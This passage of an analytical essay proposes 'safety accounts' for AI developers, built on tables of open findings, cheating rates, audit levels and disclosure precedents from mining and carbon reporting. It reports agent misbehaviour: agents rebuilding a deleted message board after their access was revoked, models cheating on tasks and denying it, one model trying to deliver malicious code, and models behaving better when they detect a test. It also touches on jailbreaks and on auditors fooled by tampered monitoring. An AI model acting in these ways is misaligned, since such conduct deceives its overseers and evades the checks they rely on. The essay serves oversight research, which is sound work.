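| Reopened | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Fixed | −1 | −5 | −12 | −18 |
| Closed on retiring a model | −1 | −3 | −6 | −10 |
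| Closing stock | 9 | 14 | 17 | 40 |

The total is 40 at both the start and the end of the period, but the number of severe findings more than doubled. A reader who saw only the last column would miss that increase. The staff fixed half of the initial minor problems and made little progress on the severe ones, perhaps because the minor ones were easier.

The developer could hide this by regrading five of the severe findings as moderate, which would leave it with four severe findings at the end of the quarter, the same number as at the start. So the table needs another row for changes of grade (−5 severe, +5 moderate, 0 in total), plus a published scale. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed one for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. It grades them by what an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).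 That scale would not suit an agent that disobeys its user. METR scores its cases by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. Nobody has a way to convert one scale into the other, so a developer would do better to use both than to invent a combined score.

The row for reopened findings matters because a problem can return after a developer has marked it fixed. After OpenAI's agents had used their message board, the company rebuilt the system, revoked credentials and deleted the board. The agents then re-created it by another method, according to Scientific American. A developer that had entered "fixed" after deleting the board would have had to reopen the finding.

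The ten findings removed when a model was retired deserve the most suspicion. Retirement ends the danger from that model, provided nobody can still run it, but its successor may have much the same training and the same faults. If six of the ten problems also occur in the successor, the true closing stock is 46. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. At that pace, a developer could clear a good part of its list every quarter just by releasing new versions. The fair rule is to test the successor for each old finding before closing that finding.

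More searching raises the count, and it can also hide an improvement. Imagine that 15 of the 25 new findings were faults in older models that a better test uncovered, and only 10 were really new. The opening stock should then have been 55, and the corrected account is:

55 + 10 + 3 − 18 − 10 = 40

Counting all the problems now known, the stock fell from 55 to 40 during the quarter, although the reported total didn't change. The 15 older faults belong in a separate row, like the reappraisals in the forest account. A developer should also state how many hours it spent searching, because otherwise the easiest way to shrink the list is to stop looking.

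All this depends on what counts as one finding. In public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan, participants made 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave and succeeded 157,308 times, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Many of those successes presumably exploited the same weaknesses. A finding should therefore be an underlying weakness, with the successful attempts as evidence for it. Engineers will sometimes disagree about whether two tricks exploit one weakness or two, so developers' totals are hard to compare even when each developer keeps a consistent list.

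### Cheating rates as a condition account

A condition account needs a fixed reference level, and for cheating the obvious one is zero. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

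The table gives some of the rates from December 2026. The Claude and Grok rates come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
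| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates come from an outsider who ran the same test on every model, which makes them better than most of what developers publish. Turning them into a condition account for a company is harder.

A combined rate for a company with several models depends on how the models are weighted. If Google's customers gave 90% of their tasks to Hydrogen and 10% to Neon, the combined rate would be 17.5%. With the shares reversed, it would be 9.1%. The combined rate could therefore fall by almost half because customers switched models, even if neither model's behavior changed. The account should give each model's rate and share of use alongside any combined figure.

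Tests change too, and Gray Swan's benchmark for hidden malicious instructions is already at version 2.0. A compiler can link results from two versions by running one model on both, as happened when the tests changed for GPT-6 Astra, but only while that model is still available. Developers retire models after a few months, so they would have to run the old model on both versions before switching it off.

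The same model can also answer differently on different days, as the biosecurity group SecureBio explains in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). The group repeatedly gives models the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models were stable in October, but early in November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A condition account would need a score at the start and end of each period, but a system card gives only the score at launch.

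The measured level of cheating also depends heavily on who wrote the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks in July cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's test, but on another benchmark Fable cheated about 10% of the time and Opus about 30%. The pseudonymous researcher peralice describes that benchmark as work in progress in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its own cheating figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A safety account should label its scores the same way and never compare scores from different tests.

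### Models that recognise a test

A more serious problem for the reference level is that a model may behave better because it has detected that it is being tested. In October AISI (2026) announced the results of an investigation into its July incident, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the later Opus 5.5 in 0%.

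Part of this large fall may be a real improvement in alignment (whether a model acts as intended). But the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI's researchers say they cannot tell how much of the fall came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Take a model that cheats in 30% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 5% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in a fifth of runs, its measured rate is:

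0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

If a later version is suspicious in four-fifths of runs and otherwise behaves the same, the rate falls to:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The score has improved by 15 points, but in real work, where it suspects nothing, the new version still cheats 30% of the time.

There is some evidence of such a gap. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, its cheating rate on one task fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice describes it as very tentative and says such measurements are expensive. But a developer has a bigger budget and could publish the gap as a row in the account. Anthropic already measures part of the problem. By the company's own scoring, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that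 affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour.

A model can also score well because it is incompetent. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in AISI's scenarios, but the main reason it gave in its recorded reasoning was practical obstacles, not that an attack would be wrong. Its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver one in 7% and 32% of runs. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually said that the results it was seeing were fabricated. If a model scores zero because it is weak, the next version may do worse even if its intentions are no worse. The account should record the reason for a score beside it when testers can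 determine that reason.

Asking models directly doesn't solve the problem. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when questioned separately by Järviniemi and colleagues, that an attack would harm a real person. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. This means a bad result deserves more weight than a good one, and a safety account could reflect this by never describing a good score as proof that a model is safe.

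### Risk is not conserved

The main objection to this accounting is that its arithmetic has nothing to do with danger. Unlike risk, mass is conserved, so a gap in the timber account points to an error. A developer can fix 18 findings and still become more dangerous by releasing one very capable model. It can also discover 30 more findings without becoming more dangerous, since the faults already existed. The table of open findings balances in both cases, but no accounting identity connects its closing stock to the chance of a disaster.

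The disasters that matter most also leave no series of figures to learn from. If a developer has gone 12 quarters without a catastrophe, that is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if the chance had been 22% a quarter, or 63% a year, a clean record would still have had about a 5% chance:

0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

A statistician would need about 300 years without an incident to rule out a risk of 1% a year with the same confidence. The developer would also have to keep operating the same sort of models throughout, but it replaces them every few months.

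Near misses are more common, and they help a little. In AISI's incident, a human reviewer refused the malicious code, and AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. An account could record whether a developer's safeguard, an alert stranger, or luck stopped each incident. A growing share stopped only by strangers would be a bad sign. But nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, or whether that ratio stays the same as models improve.

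Small misdeeds are also an uncertain guide to the risk of disaster. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that they are a warning about settings where more is at stake. An August study by Anthropic gives this view some support. According to InternetUA, it found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. A cheating rate is therefore worth watching, but this evidence doesn't show how much a fall from 8% to 4% reduces the risk of disaster.

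A balanced table still shows what people found, fixed and dropped, even though the objection is right about danger. Because the opening stock must equal the last closing stock, a finding cannot disappear between one report and the next. Someone has to record it as fixed, regraded or closed with a retired model, and an outsider can then ask about that entry. Developers' current documents don't allow this. The table should have a modest title, such as "known unresolved problems", so that nobody mistakes it for a measure of safety.

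There are also ways to estimate what nobody has found yet. Ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two teams search the same model separately, and one finds 20 problems, the other finds 15 and 10 are the same, the estimated total is:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different problems between them, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every problem was equally easy to find. A fault that a model conceals would probably escape both teams, so the estimate is probably too low, especially for the faults that people worry about most.

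### Why a price is harder still

Pricing the risk would let a developer measure danger in the same units as revenue. The price would be the expected cost, which is the probability times the damage, as in the hospital lawsuit. If experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe between 0.01% and 1%, the expected yearly cost is between $100 million and $10 billion. The low end is a minor expense for a frontier developer, but the high end could wipe out its profit. No market price can narrow the range, and Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover the worst cases. The damage estimate would also have to include a price for human lives.

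Better methods may come eventually, but the field isn't close to having them. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) examined five research traditions and drew on a workshop of 22 experts. They produced an agenda of open questions about how to model AI risk quantitatively, which is still well short of a method that an accountant could apply.

A price would also make the account volatile. If the experts changed the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected cost would rise from $1 billion to $2 billion, even with no new incident or model. That revision could be larger than everything else in the table. Something similar has already happened in Anthropic's income statement, where a change in the value of its convertible notes was much larger than its operating loss.

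The cost of repair is easier to establish, and the early SEEA used the cost of prevention in much the same way. But repair cost measures how hard a problem is to fix, not how dangerous it is. The missing biological filters on contractors' chats were probably cheap to switch on, while a harmless fault deep in a model's training might cost millions to remove, so pricing both by repair cost would make the harmless fault look far worse. The money column should therefore contain only what the developer has spent or owes because of an incident or a finding, such as repairs, compensation and fines.

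## Who would prepare and check a safety account

A developer's employees seem the natural people to compile a safety account because they run its tests, read the transcripts and pay its bills. Statistical offices struggle to get environmental data. If that is because they are outsiders collecting from many holders, and if a developer already holds its own records, an account of one developer avoids this problem.

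Each premise is true of only some data. Even if both were true of all of it, readers would still have to decide whether to believe an account that a developer had compiled about itself.

### What an insider still doesn't know

The first premise explains two of the problems statistical offices have. They need data from many bodies, each with its own rules, and they have to suppress totals that would reveal one firm's answers. A developer that publishes its own figures has neither problem, because it can get its safety budget from its finance department and publish it.

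But some environmental data are missing because nobody collected them. When the Bureau of Economic Analysis looked for figures on American soil and wild fish, it found doubtful ones or none, and better access would not have helped. AI developers have gaps of this kind too. Anthropic took most of a year to turn on the missing filters for its contractors' chats, and about seven months to find a January security incident in its own transcripts.

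An account compiled inside the company would avoid the delays of asking others for data, but it would not help with problems the company hasn't looked for.

### Records in other hands

How far the second premise holds depends on the table:

| Part of the account | What the developer holds | What others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Payroll, invoices, project records | Suppliers' copies of the invoices |
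| Compute | Logs of what each job was for | Cloud companies' records of rented chip-hours |
| Incidents | Transcripts of its own tests, many customers' conversations | Victims' logs and losses, outside testers' transcripts |
| Open findings | Its own list of known problems | Problems that outsiders have found but not reported |
| Test results | Results of its own tests | Results of outsiders' tests |

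The premise is most likely to hold for spending, because the developer has all the records it needs and its suppliers' copies are useful only as a check. It is least likely to hold for incidents. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the developer may have a conversation that looks like ordinary security work. The hospital knows that its computers have stopped working, but not that a model was involved. Neither has enough information to record the incident correctly.

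Sometimes the developer doesn't even have a record of the conversation. A developer may move a customised model to a data centre that the customer controls, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies. Some business customers also negotiate contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts. When a company lets anyone download a model, as Meta has done, it has no record of most of what people do with the model.

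Outside testers also hold some of the evidence. AISI ran the July test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 overstepped, so a complete account for Anthropic would have depended on AISI reporting what it found.

The shoe company PUMA had a much worse version of this problem. In November 2011 it published an "environmental profit and loss account" (PUMA, 2011), which valued the environmental harm from its business in 2010 at €145 million. Only €8 million of that came from its own offices, shops, warehouses and logistics. The other €137 million, or 94%, came from suppliers such as tanneries and cattle farms, over which PUMA admitted it had limited control. PUMA lacked its own data for nearly all of the account. AI is more concentrated, because most use of a closed model passes through computers that the developer owns or rents.

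A developer could also obtain some of the missing records through its contracts with cloud companies, larger customers and many of its testers, by requiring them to report chip-hours, incidents and findings every quarter. A statistical office may have the legal power to require answers, but it has no commercial relationship with those who must provide them. Contracts wouldn't cover the hospital in the example, or anyone else who was harmed without knowing how.

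### The price of an honest entry

After these corrections, a developer still has better access to its safety data than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose from recording them. A severe open finding might delay a product, alarm investors or help someone suing the company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that verifying safety falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire, while competition rewards speed.

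People can usually under-report without lying, by grading a problem too leniently or postponing the search for it. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster, which found that the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while everyone complied with the formal procedures. Similarly, every table in a safety account could easily balance while nobody asks about the empty rows.

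Lawyers may add to the pressure, since a written finding can be used as evidence in court. But Kierans and colleagues argue that good records protect a careful company. American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly lacked one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. On this view, a developer that kept no list of known problems couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that its rivals kept none either. The argument seems right for a company that fixes what it finds, but a company with 30 severe findings and no intention of fixing them is legally better off if it never writes the list.

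Even an honest developer also can't publish some information, for reasons beyond security. Privacy law limits who may see some data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. So someone who is allowed to see the evidence has to examine it and report whether the published figures match it.

### Four ways to divide the work

The main options differ in what the compiler or checker can see, how independent that person is, and how much the public learns:

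| | Access | Independence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | All its own records | None | Whatever the company chooses |
| Company with an auditor | Company sees everything; auditor sees what the contract allows | Partial, especially if the company pays | Company's tables and an auditor's opinion |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Often little |
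| Statistical office | Answers to its surveys, and other agencies' records | High | Industry totals, if it can publish them safely |

A company working alone can start a safety account immediately, and Anthropic's one-week measure of safety compute shows that this can produce something useful, but the company can also stop at any time.

A statistical office would be the least suitable compiler of a single company's account, even though the proposal is modeled on the work of such offices. Its confidentiality rules could prevent it from publishing even a total for all five developers. Statisticians would be more useful writing the definitions, because they have the expertise and developers would benefit from bad definitions.

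A regulator can punish a company that refuses to answer, and can read information that would be dangerous to publish. California already receives confidential reports on this basis. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit and retain enough specialists to audit AI companies, or keep pace with the technology. They also don't want any one institution to have so much power over AI. AISI partly answers the first concern. According to the same paper, AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. But testing a few models before release is a smaller job than checking several companies' incident lists every quarter.

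In financial reporting, a company prepares its own accounts and an auditor checks them, an arrangement with well-known faults. The company normally chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that annoys a big client may lose it. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so their auditors would face this problem from the start.

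Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors conduct the audits and a public body accredit and supervise them, as the PCAOB does for financial auditors. Under a similar plan for a safety account, the developer would compile the tables, an accredited auditor would check them, and a regulator would receive the full version and discipline the auditor if necessary. Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, could provide the legal basis for part of this arrangement.

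### What four levels of audit can catch

How much an auditor's opinion is worth depends on how far the auditor could look. Besides the "reasonable" assurance of an ordinary audit, financial auditors offer "limited" assurance, which requires less evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for AI. Each includes the access of the levels below it:

| Level | Length | Added access | What it could still miss | Rough cost | Feasible when (estimate from January 2026) |
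|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Undisclosed models; practice that differs from the documents; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Compute records, past incidents, records of decisions, interviews with staff | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
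| 3. High | Several years | Models' inner workings, training data, internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

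The dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment starting soon after the paper appeared, and the cost figures are rough guesses. Even if the actual costs are several times higher, a company whose operating costs were about $17 billion in six months can afford them. Qualified people and secure ways to give them access are harder to find.

At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and the review is so short that some other fields wouldn't call it an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of level 1. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In 2026, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report and a few weeks of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. These reviews still look closer to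 level 1 than level 2, because each covered only a small part of what the company does.

An auditor with so narrow a scope can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The auditor may test the well-behaved public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The company may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the test. Or the public product may be secure while the servers holding the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) are easy to break into. They want auditors to examine the whole company, which a safety account also needs to cover.

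For a table of open findings, the auditor has two quite different jobs. The easier one is to check the entries that are there. Suppose a developer claims to have fixed a large number of findings, but 5% of the fixes don't work. An auditor who retests 50 at random will find at least one bad fix about 92% of the time:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Finding problems that the developer left out is harder, because no sample drawn from the list can reveal them. The auditor has to start from other sources, such as raw transcripts, staff interviews, outside complaints or messages between engineers, and then check whether each problem found there is on the list. Level 2 allows some of this. Only level 3 gives the auditor authority to look anywhere, and Brundage and colleagues don't consider level 3 technically feasible yet.

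Compute is easier to check for completeness because others often have records of it too. If cloud companies billed a developer for 100 million chip-hours and its compute table accounts for 93 million, the auditor can ask about the other 7 million, which may reflect bad bookkeeping or an unreported training run. This restores some of the two-sided checking that national accountants get from comparing buyers' records with sellers'. The check fails where the developer owns the chips, unless the auditor can read meters or logs that the developer can't alter. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust.

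Auditors also need a defined standard to check against. An opinion that a developer has "adequate safeguards" depends on what the auditor considers adequate. If the opinion is instead that the developer had 40 open findings on 31 December, counted by a published rule, others can much more easily show whether it is wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a model can become misleading within days as the company makes changes, and want auditors to withdraw conclusions when that happens. A correct closing stock for 31 December remains correct for that date, though nobody should rely on it to describe the situation in March.

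Secrecy is the easiest problem to solve. Companies already let financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers read sensitive material under strict conditions. An AI auditor could work at the company's offices on monitored computers, give the board the full report and publish a shorter one. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could assume the worst and state that assumption in the audit opinion, as financial auditors sometimes do. Newer methods would let an auditor run tests without seeing the developer's secrets or revealing the tests to the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried one such method, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

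Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and these organisations might well gain from more auditing. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and someone trying to oversell audits wouldn't include the paper's warnings about what each level can miss.

### Mine-safety records that were already public

Nobody has tested whether publishing a safety account changes what an AI developer does, but there is good evidence from mining about the same kind of move that a satellite account involves.

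The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety citations and injuries in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a notice whenever they receive an "imminent danger" order. The federal mine-safety agency, MSHA, already published all this information on its website, so the law only added it to documents that investors read.

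In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) used this to isolate the effect of the move, comparing mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with mines whose owners didn't. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the requirement reduced citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies changed how they worked and didn't just improve their paperwork. In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, Woody reports that 151 owners were SEC-registered and that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, so shorter inspections alone wouldn't explain the fall in citations.

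This was probably because investors noticed. When a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an SEC filing as well as on the agency's website, mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much as when it appeared only on the website. Share prices also typically fell 1.4 percentage points more after a citation. So a separate table may be easy to ignore, but putting it beside the financial statements can help a good deal.

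Government inspectors enter mines and write citations whether or not the owner agrees, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) publishes the hours they spend there. Owners themselves report injuries at their mines, but an injury such as a crushed hand is hard to dispute. No government inspector records findings inside AI developers. If developers had to include incident counts in their annual reports and the counts then fell by 11%, the cause might be safer models or less searching for incidents, and no independent record would show which.

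Pressure from investors also works best on listed companies. The mine study can't show how OpenAI would respond if it had to publish the same tables before it went public.

### Emissions in British annual reports

A British law had a similar effect on pollution. For financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013, it required British companies with shares listed on major exchanges to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in Europe from 2009 to 2018. (The paper gives the total as 127, so one of the three numbers must be off.)

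The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much emissions changed at British companies and at others. Suppose both groups start at 100 tonnes, and the British companies fall to 87 while the others fall to 95. The others' drop of 5 tonnes shows roughly what would have happened without the law, so the remaining 8 tonnes of the British drop are attributed to the law. The real calculation also adjusted for differences in size, debt, industry trends and other factors. By that estimate, the law reduced emissions by about 8%, with no significant effect on gross margins (sales minus the cost of what was sold, as a share of sales).

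As with the mines, the numbers were already public. Industrial plants in the EU's carbon trading system had to report their emissions to an open register, but readers had to work out which company owned each plant and add up the figures themselves. More than two-thirds of the British companies were also reporting voluntarily through an international scheme, so it is a little surprising that the law made any difference. Downar and colleagues think the annual report worked as a kind of public shaming.

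The findings call for some caution because twenty-four companies is a small group and the same law introduced other environmental reporting duties, which may have had their own effects. The study also didn't cover plants outside Europe, so companies might have moved some pollution there undetected, although the researchers cite earlier work that found no sign of this. They left out power stations because Britain introduced an extra carbon charge for electricity producers in the same year.

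*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019), another study of the law, found a fall of about 16%. It used voluntary reports and private estimates, whereas Downar and colleagues used figures that outside verifiers had checked in the same way before and after the law. The two studies may also cover different companies, so the difference in data may not explain the whole gap. Still, the smaller figure is safer to use.

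AI also lacks verified data. An engineer can calculate a power plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of gas it burns. Downar and colleagues call greenhouse gases a relative exception among the social effects that companies report. They write that without an agreed way to measure something, it is difficult and perhaps impossible for a third party to verify the outcome. There is currently no agreed way to measure open findings or cheating rates. The British law probably wouldn't have achieved much if each company had measured emissions in its own unit.

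British corporate groups with more sites, more foreign emissions and more lines of business cut their emissions by less. A law that influences a company devoted to AI may likewise have less effect on an AI division inside a much larger business such as Alphabet.

### Puma's account and its successor

PUMA's environmental profit and loss account is the closest thing to a corporate satellite account. Like a satellite account, it didn't change the core figures, so the €145 million had no effect on PUMA's net earnings. PUMA's parent company, now called Kering, extended the method to its whole group, which includes Gucci and Saint Laurent. Kering's *Environmental Profit & Loss Account* (2019), a presentation for a SEEA workshop in New York, sums up the method as estimating a physical footprint, such as tonnes of emissions or litres of water, and multiplying it by a price for the harm.

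The account breaks several of the SEEA's rules, despite its name. It covers suppliers outside the group, so its boundary differs from that of the financial statements. Its prices represent the cost to society, while the SEEA's monetary tables use market prices. Kering described the account as unrelated to its financial results, according to Sustainable Brands' *Kering Releases EP&L Methodology to Encourage Wider Adoption of Natural Capital Accounting*.

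A company that designs its own account can also choose its headline figure. Reuters Events reports that the value of Kering's impacts rose 11%, from €773 million in 2013 to €857 million in 2016, while the impact per €1,000 of revenue fell 7%, from €74 to €69. Kering was still widening the scope of its analysis, so part of the increase in the total may have come from better coverage, which a SEEA table would put in a separate row. The headline figure in Kering's *2023 Financial Document* (2024) was a 58% fall since 2015 in impact relative to the size of the business. Kering printed it among its key figures, a few lines below revenue and profit, but it does not by itself show whether total harm rose or fell.

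Kering was still using the method in its 2025 sustainability report, some 15 years after the first figures, according to GreentechLead's *Kering Cuts Carbon Emissions by 34%*. An auditor also checks part of the account. Kering's *Document d'enregistrement universel 2023* (2024) reports that one of the firms that audit its financial statements gave limited assurance on a selection of the environmental figures. That assurance report appears in the same volume as the audited accounts. So an auditor can give assurance on unusual tables published beside ordinary financial ones, at least at this lower level.

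Kering has no comparison group, so nobody can tell from these figures whether keeping the account reduced the harm. The company could start with quantities that people already knew how to measure, whereas an AI developer that multiplied its "footprint" by a price would have trouble both measuring the footprint and setting the price.

### Climate standards and the SEC's stalled rule

International standard-setters have since issued standards closer to the SEEA pattern. Under IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in June 2023, companies disclose their emissions and climate risks. Under its companion standard, IFRS S1, the report must cover the same group and period as the financial statements and normally come out at the same time. These rules could apply to a safety account almost word for word.

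IFRS S2 has applied since January 2024, but only where a government or stock exchange adopts it or a company volunteers. More than 30 jurisdictions have adopted it or taken steps to do so. In December 2025 the board relaxed some of the emissions requirements, mostly for banks and other financial companies, starting in 2027. The standard leaves each jurisdiction to decide whether the figures must be audited. Its measurement rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which companies had already used for about two decades.

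In March 2024 the SEC adopted an American version, which would have made many large listed companies report material emissions and eventually obtain assurance on them. Companies would also have had to disclose some of the costs of severe weather in a note to their audited statements. Opponents sued, the SEC suspended the rule within a month, and no company has had to comply with it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule in court. That September the appeals court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again.

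The mine-safety requirement was harder to remove because Congress had written it into a statute. A statute would probably also protect developers' safety tables better than an agency rule would.
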